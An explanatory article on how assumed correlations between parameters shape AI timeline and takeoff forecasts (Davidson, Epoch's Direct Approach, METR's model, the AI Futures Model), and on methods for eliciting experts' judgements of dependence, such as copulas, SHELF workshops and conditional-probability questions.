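A positive correlation between training requirements and the gap narrows the range of AGI dates but widens the range of takeoff speeds. Higher requirements delay AGI, while a wider gap, for given requirements, brings it forward because AI starts to help with research at a lower level of compute. If the two rise together, these effects on the date partly cancel. But both slow takeoff, so their effects on its speed add up. A wider gap takes longer to cross, and higher requirements slow the crossing because by then the largest training run already uses a big share of the world's chips and can't expand that share much.

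Davidson wrote in a footnote that the correlations were probably too high, "extremizing the tail outcomes", but that the sampling has the opposite bias because no parameter can fall outside its conservative and aggressive values. Finding out which bias is larger would require a rerun. The website has two Monte Carlo analyses with different training requirements. Lowering the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034 and shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Neither analysis sets the correlations to zero, and nobody appears to have published one that does.

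Davidson's analysis of parameter importance can't show how correlations affect the forecast, because it changes one parameter at a time and holds the others fixed. It does help identify which correlations matter most to test in a rerun. It ranks training requirements first in importance for takeoff speed and the FLOP gap second. By the variance formula for two inputs, a given error in the correlation between those two should distort the spread of takeoff speeds more than the same error for any other pair.

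The model also introduces dependence outside the matrix. When a draw implies that today's AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, the program redraws every parameter except the training requirements until the draw no longer implies this. Davidson exempted the requirements because Bio Anchors had already adjusted them for the absence of such AI, and adjusting them again would count the same evidence twice. The correction therefore changes only the other parameters, which is why the median gap drops from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

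This is a reasonable way to remove impossible worlds, but the simulation no longer uses Davidson's stated distribution for the gap. An interviewer who noticed the conflict could have asked which belief to revise. Perhaps 4 OOMs was too high, or the distribution for training requirements was too low.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) plots the simulated date of full automation against the length of takeoff, which shows the joint distribution of the outputs. The dates are now outdated. The same model gives full automation around 2030 if effective compute grows about twelvefold a year instead of the original 2.5-fold, and if AI could already automate a few per cent of AI research in 2024. This revision changed the inputs but did not address their correlations.

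Forecasters also use the model to compare scenarios in which all parameters take their aggressive values or all take their conservative ones. Epoch AI's instructions describe these values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, but in the report they are the limits. If they are percentiles, the chance that three parameters are all at least as aggressive as in the aggressive scenario is one in 20 when they always move together and one in 8,000 when they are independent. Treating the aggressive scenario as a one-in-20 case therefore assumes perfect dependence.

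A narrative scenario uses a single combination of values for all its parameters. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed story is useful even if that story is unlikely.

### A poll of separate quantities

The Direct Approach, a 2023 forecast by Epoch AI, has no correlation matrix. It estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from the length of text, K, that an AI would have to write before a human judge could reliably tell it from an expert's. An internal poll supplied the distribution for K, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The poll also supplied the slowdown factor s, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge would. Its median was 53.1, with 15th and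 85th percentiles of 9.84 and 290.

The poll also supplied distributions for the rate of algorithmic improvement relative to that in computer vision, the limit on that improvement, and the gains from specialised chips. The appendix describes the simulation as drawing each parameter from its own distribution and gives no correlations between parameters.

For K and s, this choice has large consequences. A perfect judge needs K/s tokens, so the AI's remaining prediction error has to be inversely proportional to K/s. Under the scaling law that Epoch AI uses, with its central exponents and the best split between model size and data, this error falls roughly as training compute to the power 0.15. Turning that around gives

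log₁₀(compute) = constant + 6.5 × (log₁₀ K - log₁₀ s).

The poll's intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.80 OOM for K and 0.71 for s. If the two are independent, the required compute has a standard deviation of about 7 OOMs. This falls to 4.9 at a correlation of 0.5 and rises to 8.5 at -0.5. (The published forecast is narrower because Epoch AI then adjusts for the fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived and that the method gives an upper bound.) A respondent who thinks that judges have trouble following long documents would expect a high s to go with a high K. The poll could have included one extra question to check whether anyone thought so.

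The correlation between spending and algorithms, the more obvious pair, matters much less in this model. With the distributions in the appendix, a correlation of 0.5 between spending growth and algorithmic progress raises the standard deviation of their sum only from 0.26 to 0.28 OOM a year. The effect is small because the distribution for spending growth is narrow.

Epoch AI notes that extrapolative models like this one could produce wider distributions than models with explicit economic processes, and that they can overstate the chance of especially long timelines. Its later model, GATE, has such processes, including feedback between AI progress and the wider economy. This feedback makes the outcomes depend on one another, but a user who is uncertain about several inputs still has to decide whether to sample them jointly or independently.

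### Independence depends on the choice of parameters

A newer model shows how easily a correlation can enter without anyone choosing its value. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its author, Thomas Kwa, draws the parameters independently from triangular distributions. Research output in the model is

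R = (L / (1 - f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is human labour, f is the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to compute.

Kwa draws the sum of α and ζ, between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that sum, between 0.12 and 0.35, then calculates the two exponents from these. Kwa points out that the exponents are therefore not independent. If the triangular distributions are symmetric, the correlation between the exponents is about -0.65, because a larger share for labour leaves a smaller one for compute. If Kwa had drawn α and ζ independently instead, the sum and the share would have been correlated. So saying that all of a model's parameters are independent has a definite meaning only if we know which quantities its author counted as parameters.

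Other dependence in Kwa's model comes from the equations. Every run starts with algorithmic efficiency improving fivefold a year and uses the same compute path, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Because compute growth doesn't vary between runs, it can't be correlated with other parameters. But changing the path still changes algorithmic progress, since doubling compute raises research output by about 60% at the central value of ζ.

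Kwa's sensitivity analysis varies one parameter at a time and draws the rest from their distributions. The two parameters that delay automation the most are β, which measures how fast research gets harder, and 1/v, which measures how much more effective compute it takes to automate further tasks. Kwa concludes that automation after 2036 would require high values of both.

How likely that is depends on their joint distribution. Suppose "high" means β above 0.9 and 1/v above 3.6. If the triangular distributions are again symmetric, β is high in 4% of runs and 1/v in 10%. Both are high in 0.4% of runs if the parameters are independent, and in 4% if they always rise together. A forecaster who suspects that AI research is harder than it looks would expect some positive correlation, and should give late dates more weight than the independent version does. Kwa's median date for 99% automation of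 AI research, 2032, would probably change much less.

### *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used simulations to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive, and a companion simulation covered the takeoff that would follow. Jurkovic and Lifland's instructions for the code, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, do not mention correlations. They explain that the takeoff simulation leaves out growth in training compute and uncertainty about how much AI speeds up research. A parameter with no uncertainty cannot be correlated with anything, so leaving out this uncertainty also removed any dependence between the speed-up and the other parameters.

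The same group, now the AI Futures Project, replaced these simulations with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. METR counts 33 parameters in it, compared with eight in Kwa's model. The group specified correlations between the parameters that govern how quickly AI's coding improves and those that govern how quickly its research taste improves. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The equations add further dependence, because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding.

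One output of the model illustrates the combined effect of the specified correlations and the equations. Suppose AI does all AI research and only its research taste continues to improve. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of the research speed-up then took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, doubling times shrink at least that quickly in 17% of all simulations and in 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. So a very fast takeoff is about twice as likely in those early-arrival simulations as in the full set. The group does not appear to have published a run that separates the correlations from the equations, so it is unclear how much each contributes to this difference.

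Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, was not sure that the dependence built into it should be positive. He saw a case for the opposite pattern, because if AGI comes late, vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then and takeoff could be extremely fast.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The project's mid-2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier again and changed how the model sets the effective compute needed for this milestone. The model now extrapolates coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers), company revenue and the length of coding tasks AI can complete, then mixes the three results using each forecaster's weights.

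Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave much the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement justifies less confidence the more the methods share their errors. If three estimates have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is √((1 + 2ρ)/3) times that of a single estimate. This factor is 0.58 if the errors are independent and 0.93 if ρ is 0.8. The same person chose the parameters for all three methods, and according to the project, a subconscious wish to confirm existing views may have influenced the choices, so a slight increase in confidence seems about right.

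Shared data can also make parameters within one method depend on each other. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Its parameters are the present uplift, the doubling time and the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo sets these to 2, five months and 20, so uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

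Part of the evidence comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later. At face value, uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months, which would put the milestone five months away. If the later answers were inflated and the true uplift was 2, a forecaster who corrects the present uplift but keeps the same doubling time would put the milestone eight months away. But the correction also lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months, which would put the milestone 15 months away. If respondents had inflated uplift minus one by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would not change. The forecaster therefore needs a view on how the errors in the two surveys are related, as well as on the error in each.

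Leaving something out of a model can create or remove dependence. The AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, which makes them perfectly dependent. Lifland thinks modeling data properly would probably make timelines a bit longer. The project also now makes all its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This excludes government action, which could delay several milestones together.

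These models mostly leave out deployment lag, the third parameter in the running example. Davidson's model assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, although its milestones refer to tasks that companies could automate within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for this and other omissions, which raised the 90th percentile for takeoff from 12.5 years to 20 but left the median at about 3. Davidson expected longer lags for weaker AI than for stronger AI, but the adjusted percentiles alone do not show that belief.

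### Adjusting a forecast without losing its dependence

Forecasters often make adjustments of this kind because few of them fully trust their models. In AI 2027, for example, one forecaster's April 2025 model gave a median of 2028, but their overall judgement was 2030. If a forecaster moves the date by hand, it is unclear what should happen to everything that depends on it.

One participant in the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update found a neat solution. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The forecaster thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Instead of moving the dates, the forecaster reweighted whole simulations. With only three periods, and 90% for "nearly 90%", the weights would be:

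| Automated Coder arrives | Model | Forecaster | Weight of each simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 20% | 2 |

Reweighting doesn't change the parameters or takeoff in any simulation, so the model's takeoff forecast for a given arrival date stays the same. Suppose takeoff lasts less than a year in 50% of the simulations in the top row, 30% in the middle row and 10% in the bottom row. Reweighting lowers the overall chance of such a takeoff from 42% to 38%, even though the forecaster has given no new opinion about takeoff.

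The method works well only if the model already represents dependence well. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's doubts would not want a later date to imply a slower takeoff. The forecaster in question also changed takeoff directly, capping its length at two, five or ten years in some simulations and setting a minimum of six months in a quarter of them.

### What surveys and expert panels ask

Expert surveys mostly collect marginals. AI Impacts, for example, asks AI researchers when particular milestones will arrive. In its 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human occupations. The difference between these medians is not the wait respondents expect between the two milestones, and it doesn't show whether they would expect a shorter wait if the earlier milestone came soon.

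Some questions in the AI Impacts surveys come closer to measuring dependence. Respondents have estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level machine intelligence. These estimates are conditional on the milestone arriving, but not on when it arrives, so they don't show whether respondents associate short timelines with fast takeoff. Respondents have also imagined a past decade with half as much of some input, such as research effort or the fall in computing costs, and estimated how much less AI would have progressed. These answers describe each input's effect on AI progress, but don't show whether a respondent who learned that computing costs had fallen more slowly would also expect less research effort.

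The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI experts new questions. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Each description covers several abilities at once, so this is a coarse question about a joint outcome. If an expert expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robotics, none of the descriptions will fit, and readers can't learn this from the expert's answer.

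Risk modellers have made more use of conditional questions. In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that drew on a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts related AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks to factors such as the chance that an attack succeeds. Each estimate is therefore conditional on a measured capability, and a rise in that capability can move several factors together. This leaves open how the factors depend on one another at a given score. If AI with that score attracted more attackers than an expert had predicted, the expert might also expect a larger share of attacks to succeed, or a smaller share because the newcomers would be less skilled.

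## What can experts be asked in order to learn the dependence they believe in?

One extra question about a pair of quantities can be enough to recover the correlation an expert believes in, if the interviewer assumes a copula. Researchers in engineering, medicine and finance have tried many forms of that question. The table adapts seven of them for compute growth and algorithmic progress. The questions are for an expert who has already given the medians of the running example, 0.6 and 0.5 OOM a year. The last column gives the answers of an expert whose beliefs follow a normal copula with a correlation ρ of 0.59.

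| Form | Question | Answer if independent | Answer if ρ = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | What is the rank correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress? | 0 | 0.57 |
| Verbal scale | How are they related, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 4 | 6 |
| Conditional exceedance probability | Suppose compute growth turns out above 0.6. How likely is algorithmic progress to be above 0.5? | 50% | 70% |
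| Quadrant probability | How likely are they to be both above their medians or both below? | 50% | 70% |
| Joint probability | How likely are they to be both below their medians? | 25% | 35% |
| Concordance probability | Imagine two independent futures. If compute grows faster in the first, how likely are algorithms to improve faster in the first too? | 50% | 70% |
| Conditional quantile | Suppose compute growth turns out to be 0.8, your 84th percentile. At what percentile do you expect algorithmic progress? | 50th | 68th |

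The interviewer first needs to define each quantity precisely. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, require each one to have a single true value, even though nobody knows it yet. For example, "compute growth" might be defined as the average yearly growth of the largest training run from 2027 to 2030. The interviewer should also ask the expert to imagine learning this value without learning its cause, because the cause can change the answer, as in the earlier earthquake example.

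### Correlations and verbal scales

The most direct question asks for a rank correlation. The usual version, named after Charles Spearman, is the ordinary correlation between the percentiles of the two quantities. If its value is r, then under a normal copula

ρ = 2 sin(πr/6).

The two numbers never differ by more than 0.02, so confusing them does little harm. It is harder to know what a correlation of 0.57 looks like. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) describes two aids for experts with statistical training. The interviewer can show several scatterplots and let the expert pick the one that fits, or ask what percentage of the variance in one quantity the other would explain. If the two quantities are jointly normal, that percentage is ρ², so an answer of 35% means a correlation of either 0.59 or -0.59, and the interviewer must also ask for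 the sign.

A verbal scale lets experts express dependence without using statistics. Werner and colleagues describe one with seven points, which converts a score S into a rank correlation of (S - 4)/3. This conversion assumes that the labels are evenly spaced and mean the same to everyone. It is also coarse, because the only positive values it allows are 0.33, 0.67 and 1. An expert who calls the relation "very strong" is therefore assigned a perfect correlation, which few people who choose those words would accept.

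### Probabilities relative to the median

The conditional exceedance question asks only for a probability. Its conversion starts from a formula that Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces back to 1889. Under a normal copula, the probability that both quantities fall below their medians is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

By symmetry, the probability that both fall above their medians is the same. Compute growth has a probability of 1/2 of exceeding its median, so dividing by 1/2 gives the probability p that algorithmic progress exceeds its median given that compute growth does:

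p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and therefore ρ = sin(π(p - 0.5)).

If the expert answers 70%, the angle is 0.2π, or 36 degrees, and its sine gives a correlation of 0.59. Few experts could defend 70% against 65% or 75%, which give correlations of 0.45 and 0.71. The difference hardly matters in the running example, where answers of 65%, 70% and 75% give a 12%, 13% and 14% chance of arrival within four years, compared with 8% under independence. The direction of the dependence matters far more, since an answer of 30% gives a correlation of -0.59 and a chance of about 1.4%.

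The interviewer could ask about another percentile, but the median has two advantages. In *Eliciting Conditional and Unconditional Rank Correlations from Conditional Probabilities*, Morales, Kurowicka and Roelen compared the conversion under a normal copula and under a copula that adds as little information as possible beyond the correlation. The result depended more on the choice of copula at the 70th percentile than at the median. The answer that means independence is also 30% at the 70th percentile, rather than 50%, and an expert may not realise that "40%" expresses a positive relation.

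"Above 0.6" and "exactly 0.8" are different conditions and need different conversions. If compute growth is known to lie z standard deviations above its median, the normal copula gives algorithmic progress a probability of

Φ(ρz / √(1 - ρ²))

of exceeding its own median, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With compute growth at exactly 0.8, z is 1, and an answer of 70% implies a correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.59. Werner and colleagues cite a textbook view that exact values are easier to think about. They are certainly closer to how news arrives.

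The quadrant probability contains the same information as the conditional exceedance probability at the median. Each quantity has a 50% chance of exceeding its median, so "both above" and "both below" must be equally likely. If each outcome has probability j, the quadrant probability is 2j, and the conditional exceedance probability is j divided by 1/2, which is also 2j. An expert who answers 70% to one question and 55% to the other has therefore made a mistake, and the interviewer can point it out without assuming anything about the copula.

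The joint question asks for j directly, so the conversion becomes ρ = sin(π(2j - 0.5)). The factor of 2 doubles the effect of an error in the answer. Answering 30% or 40% instead of 35% moves the correlation to 0.31 or 0.81, and any answer above 50% is impossible. People also answer this form of the question less accurately than most other forms.

### Why concordance needs a population

Clemen and Reilly illustrate concordance with two men chosen at random. Given that the first weighs less than the second, what is the probability that he is also shorter? If the answer is P, then

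τ = 2P - 1,

where τ is Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. This step needs no assumption about the copula. A normal copula then gives ρ = sin(πτ/2), so 70% becomes a tau of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.59. That 70% leads to the same correlation as in the quadrant question is a property of the normal copula, and other copulas can separate the two answers widely.

Anyone who takes these formulas from Werner and colleagues' review should correct two slips. In terms of the copula C, Kendall's tau is

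τ = 4∬C dC - 1.

The review's formula for tau has du dv instead of dC, which weights all pairs of percentiles equally instead of by their probability. For two quantities in perfect agreement, the misprinted formula gives 1/3 instead of 1. The review's sample question also compares the two quantities with each other within each draw. For AI, the question would be whether compute grows faster than algorithms improve in one future, given that it does so in another. If the two futures are independent draws, knowing what happens in one doesn't change the probability in the other.

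Even with the right wording, the question is poorly suited to AI forecasts. Anyone can imagine picking two adult men from a population, but compute growth will take only one course from 2027 to 2030. Clemen and Reilly give the example of an endangered tree frog with a single population, where the expert has to imagine a second, separate population before the question makes sense. They think the method may be less useful for one-time events such as a species' extinction or global warming. An AI forecaster would have to imagine two complete futures, with investment, regulation and the difficulty of research drawn anew for each.

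Using AI companies as the population instead would leave out the uncertainties that the companies share. They all face the same investment climate and the same difficulty of finding ideas, and uncertainty about these is a large part of why compute growth and algorithmic progress might depend on each other across possible futures. The advantage of comparing companies is that a question like "If one company has more compute than another, how likely is it to have better algorithms?" is easy to understand, and an expert may even have data on it.

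### Asking how an estimate should move

A conditional quantile question needs only one future. The expert hears where one quantity landed and says where the other should be expected. Clemen and Reilly use the relation

expected percentile of a = 0.5 + r × (percentile of c - 0.5),

where c is compute growth, a is algorithmic progress, and percentiles run from 0 to 1. In their example, someone at the 70th percentile for height has an expected weight at the 60th percentile, so r is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. For AI, suppose the expert hears that compute growth is 0.8, the 84th percentile, and answers "70th percentile". Then r is 0.20/0.34, or 0.59, and ρ is 0.60.

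The formula assumes that the expected percentile moves in a straight line. Under a normal copula it follows a slight curve, and the same answer, the 70th percentile, implies a correlation of 0.66. The expert may also have given a median instead of an average. In that case the correlation would be 0.52, because the 70th percentile is 0.52 standard deviations above the median and compute growth is 1 standard deviation above its own. An interviewer can avoid most of this confusion by asking for a new median in OOMs a year and comparing its shift with the shift in compute growth, both in standard deviations. Clemen and Reilly suggest asking about several values and fitting the best line.

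### Two routes in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts answer questions of this kind in a workshop. They first write down their own judgements, then discuss why these differ, and finally agree on what a "rational impartial observer" who had listened to them would believe. A facilitator leads the discussion and checks the fitted distributions with the group. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) found that more than half of the clinical-trial publications it covered used some variation of SHELF.

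SHELF's extension method, which O'Hagan, in *SHELF*, lists among the additions in version 4, elicits one quantity at several fixed values of another. For compute growth and algorithmic progress the steps would be:

1. Obtain a marginal distribution for compute growth, from experts or from data.
2. Fix compute growth at its median, 0.6, and elicit a full distribution for algorithmic progress.
3. Elicit only the median of algorithmic progress at other values of compute growth, first at the 5th and 95th percentiles (0.27 and 0.93) and then at the quartiles (0.47 and 0.73).
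4. Fit a curve through these medians and move the distribution from step 2 along it, with more or less spread where the experts want it.

A simulation then draws a value for compute growth and uses the matching distribution to draw algorithmic progress.

Holzhauer and colleagues ran such a workshop in July 2019 for the drug company Novartis, where several of them worked. The company was testing an asthma drug, fevipiprant, in large trials whose results nobody at the workshop had seen. Five experts met for four hours. Earlier trials had measured how far the drug reduced eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' sputum, but not its effect on serious asthma attacks, which the large trials would test. The extension method linked the drug's effect on eosinophils to its effect on attacks.

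The marginal distribution for the fall in eosinophils came from trial data, with a median of 66%. The facilitator rounded this to 65% because round numbers are easier to imagine. The group thought that if the drug reduced eosinophils by 65%, there was a 30% chance that it would cut attacks by less than 25%, a 50% chance of less than 35%, and a 30% chance of more than 40%. The distribution fitted to these judgements had a median of 33%. The experts then gave new medians for falls in eosinophils of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%, in an order meant to make them think about each value afresh. The fitted model had less uncertainty about attacks for a 50% fall in eosinophils than for a 75% fall. The facilitator pointed this out, and the experts agreed that it matched their beliefs.

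AI forecasters who use this method must remember that the distribution in step 2 is conditional. Suppose the expert first gives algorithmic progress a standard deviation of 0.2, then repeats that figure in step 2 and raises the median by 0.059 for each extra 0.1 of compute growth. The simulated marginal then has a standard deviation of 0.23, and the correlation is 0.51. To keep the original marginal and a correlation of 0.59, the standard deviation in step 2 would have to be 0.16. The conflict between the original and simulated marginals is worth raising with the expert, who may have been too confident in the original.

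The extension method suits pairs with a natural order in time or causation. For other pairs, SHELF has a copula method:

1. Elicit a marginal distribution for each quantity separately.
2. Elicit the quadrant probability for the pair. (SHELF calls this the "concordance probability", although it involves no second draw and no population.)
3. Convert the answer to a correlation, join the marginals with a normal copula, and show the experts a plot of the result so that they can revise it.

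*Eliciting Dependent Distributions using Multivariate Normal Copulas* explains the sampling. The program draws two correlated standard normal values, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the expert's marginal distribution for that parameter. For example, draws of 1.0 and 0.4 become the 84th and 66th percentiles, which correspond to 0.8 OOM a year for compute and 0.58 for algorithms. The same procedure would work for a deployment lag with a long upper tail.

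Novartis needed this method because success required an effect on both attacks and lung function (the volume of air a patient can breathe out in one second). The experts found the quadrant probability hard to judge, so the facilitator rephrased it as a conditional exceedance probability, which is mathematically equivalent, as shown above, but was easier to judge. The experts tentatively agreed on 0.7, and a plot of 10,000 simulated pairs looked right to them. At 0.8 the points clustered too tightly, and 0.5 would have meant no relation.

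The assessment gave the drug a 4% chance of meeting all its targets, and the trials largely ruled out effects as large as the targets. Holzhauer and colleagues take this as support for expert elicitation, but warn against making too much of one example. The result is even weaker support for the judgement about dependence, because one drug has only one pair of true effects, and a single pair can hardly distinguish a quadrant probability of 0.7 from one of 0.5.

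For AI forecasts, the extension method seems the better choice when an expert believes that compute enables experiments, which then improve algorithms. An analyst could also use it to ask about deployment lag at each of several arrival dates. The copula method suits an expert who mainly believes that investment moves compute and algorithms together, since neither then comes first in the causal order.

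### Tail dependence, and what one correlation cannot express

A question about medians cannot show whether the normal copula is a good choice. At a correlation of 0.7, the normal copula and the Gumbel copula used earlier as a comparison both give a quadrant probability of 75%. They differ only further from the median. If compute growth is in its fastest quarter, the chance that algorithmic progress is also in its fastest quarter is 60% under the normal copula and 66% under the Gumbel. For the fastest 5%, the chances are the 39% and 60% given earlier.

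Upper tail dependence is the limit of such conditional probabilities as the threshold approaches the 100th percentile. Nobody can report a belief about a limit, so the interviewer has to choose a threshold. The interviewer could ask, "Suppose compute growth is in its fastest 5%, above 0.93 OOM a year. How likely is algorithmic progress to be in its fastest 5%, above 0.83?" A second question should cover the slowest 5%, below 0.27 and 0.17, because an expert may expect booms and collapses to behave differently. The answers depend on the copula, which Morales and colleagues wanted to avoid but which is useful here for choosing between copulas. Werner and colleagues mention unpublished work that elicits exceedance probabilities at several percentiles and compares them with the curves of candidate copulas.

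If the threshold is the fastest quarter, the two copulas differ by only 6 percentage points, less than most experts could reliably distinguish. If it is the fastest 5%, they differ by 21 points, but experts have to judge a future unlike anything in the data.

Breaking the extreme event into causes may make the judgement easier. Werner and colleagues describe a method by Arbenz and Canestraro, who worked with actuaries. The expert lists what could make one quantity extreme, judges how likely each cause would be if that happened, and then judges how likely each cause is to make the other quantity extreme. Suppose compute growth falls in its slowest 5%. The answers might be (with numbers chosen for illustration):

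| Cause of the slowdown | Probability of this cause | Chance that algorithmic progress is also in its slowest 5% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment collapses | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Chip supply fails | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Governments limit training | 15% | 40% | 6% |

The products add up to about 50%, compared with 39% for a normal copula with a correlation of 0.7. This expert should probably use a copula in which slow extremes cluster. The sum is valid only if the causes cover every possibility without overlapping, and if the cause explains the whole connection between the two extremes. A financial crisis that reduced investment and interrupted chip supply would need its own row. Arbenz and Canestraro report that their experts found the questions easy.

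Human-error analysts have a verbal alternative. Their scale converts a label into a number K, and the probability of event B given event A is

(1 + K × P(B)) / (K + 1).

"High" dependence sets K to 1, "medium" to 6 and "low" to 19. If B has a probability of 5%, its conditional probabilities are 53%, 19% and 10% respectively. The gap between "high" and "medium" is large, and the scale has no label for negative dependence. But it could at least start a conversation about a joint stall.

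Without any assumption about the copula, one answer leaves a great deal open. *Relation between Blomqvist's beta and other measures of concordance of copulas* (2019) works with β = 2p - 1, where p is the quadrant probability, and proves that Kendall's tau can lie anywhere from

(1 + β)²/4 - 1 to 1 - (1 - β)²/4.

For a quadrant probability of 70%, β is 0.4 and tau can be anything from -0.51 to 0.91. The low end is possible because the question does not cover order within each half. For example, compute growth and algorithmic progress could usually fall on the same side of their medians, but in the futures where both are above their medians, the fastest compute growth could occur with the slowest algorithmic progress.

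Asking experts how far apart they expect the two parameters' percentiles to be, on average, would narrow the range for tau. Spearman's footrule is 1 minus three times this average gap. Ferbar Tratar, Kokol Bukovšek and colleagues (2026) prove in *The exact region determined by Blomqvist's beta, Spearman's footrule and Kendall's tau* that once the footrule is known, the quadrant probability puts no further limit on tau. If an expert expected compute growth and algorithmic progress to land 20 percentile points (0.2) apart on average, the footrule would be 0.4, and tau would have to lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Forecasters may not be able to judge such a gap, however.

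A single correlation can't express the U-shaped belief mentioned earlier, that the deployment lag is shortest when AI progress is moderately fast. An expert with this belief could give a quadrant probability of 50%, the same as an expert who believed the variables were independent. Clemen and Reilly suggest transforming one of the variables. Here, the pace of progress could be replaced with its distance from the moderate pace, which would correlate positively with the lag. The extension method doesn't need this step, because the expert gives a median lag at each of several speeds and the U shape appears in the answers.

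## How accurately do people judge dependence?

Individual estimates of a correlation are often wrong by 0.2 to 0.3, which is a lot on a scale from -1 to 1. On average, though, people can tell strong relationships from weak ones, and in the best-known comparison of methods, asking for the correlation directly worked better than deriving it from probabilities. The common view that people are bad at stating correlations is therefore too simple. Nearly all of this evidence comes from quantities with plenty of data, such as height and weight or the returns on two stocks.

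### Business students and stock returns

In November 1997, Clemen and Reilly tested 58 business students at Babson College, about half of them studying for an MBA. Each student judged three pairs of monthly financial returns in three ways: by stating a correlation, by giving a concordance probability, and by giving a conditional quantile. The students saw how each return was distributed on its own but no scatterplot, so they had to rely on what they knew about markets. Clemen and Reilly converted the answers to rank correlations and compared them with 20 years of data. The stated correlations came out as follows:

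| Pair of monthly returns | Actual correlation | Average estimate | Average size of a student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones indices | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chrysler and a car-industry index | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The three methods were about equally accurate. Over all pairs, the average error was 0.24 for stated correlations, 0.25 for concordance probabilities and 0.24 for conditional quantiles. Students found stating a correlation somewhat easier, rating its difficulty 3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for each of the other two methods.

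Even these rough judgements were much better than assuming independence for every pair, which would have given an average error of 0.62. Answering 0.74 every time would have reduced that error to 0.26, and the typical student barely did better, although picking the best constant answer takes hindsight. The group's average estimates missed by only 0.08 to 0.14, so much of the individual error was scatter that averaging removes.

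The weakest pair, Chrysler and Eli Lilly, is the most worrying one for AI forecasts, where even the sign of a correlation can be in dispute. If the students' answers roughly followed a bell curve, the figures imply that about a quarter of the correlations they stated for this pair were negative, and that about 40% of their answers to the concordance question implied a negative correlation.

The harm from an error of 0.25 depends on the model. Clemen and Reilly tested such errors in a model of an invented airline's decision to buy an aircraft, with four pairs of correlated inputs. They raised each correlation by 0.25, lowered it by 0.25 or left it unchanged, which gave 76 valid combinations. The standard deviation of profit stayed within 13% of its original value in half of the combinations and within 22% in four fifths. Assuming independence made the standard deviation 17% too large, so at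 least half of the erroneous sets of correlations came closer to the original value than assuming independence did.

In the running example, how much a misjudged correlation distorts the forecast depends on whether the correlation is positive or negative. If the right rank correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress is 0.57, an error of up to 0.25 in either direction gives a chance of arrival within four years of between 11% and 15%. If the right value is -0.57, so that the two uncertainties largely cancel, the same error gives a chance of between 0.03% and 4%.

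### Six methods compared

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) ran two experiments, reported in *Assessing Dependence*, that compared six methods of judging dependence. Stated correlations were the most accurate, varied the least and seldom produced mathematical inconsistencies. Participants also found them the easiest.

Werner and colleagues report in their review that the participants were MBA students with some basic statistical training, and that the pairs included height and weight, two individual stocks, and a stock and an index. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and quite often implied an impossible correlation. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth in accuracy and were among the least coherent. Participants rated these two forms the most difficult. Concordance probabilities were reasonably accurate and rarely incoherent. The seven-point verbal scale did well on both accuracy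 and coherence despite its coarse steps.

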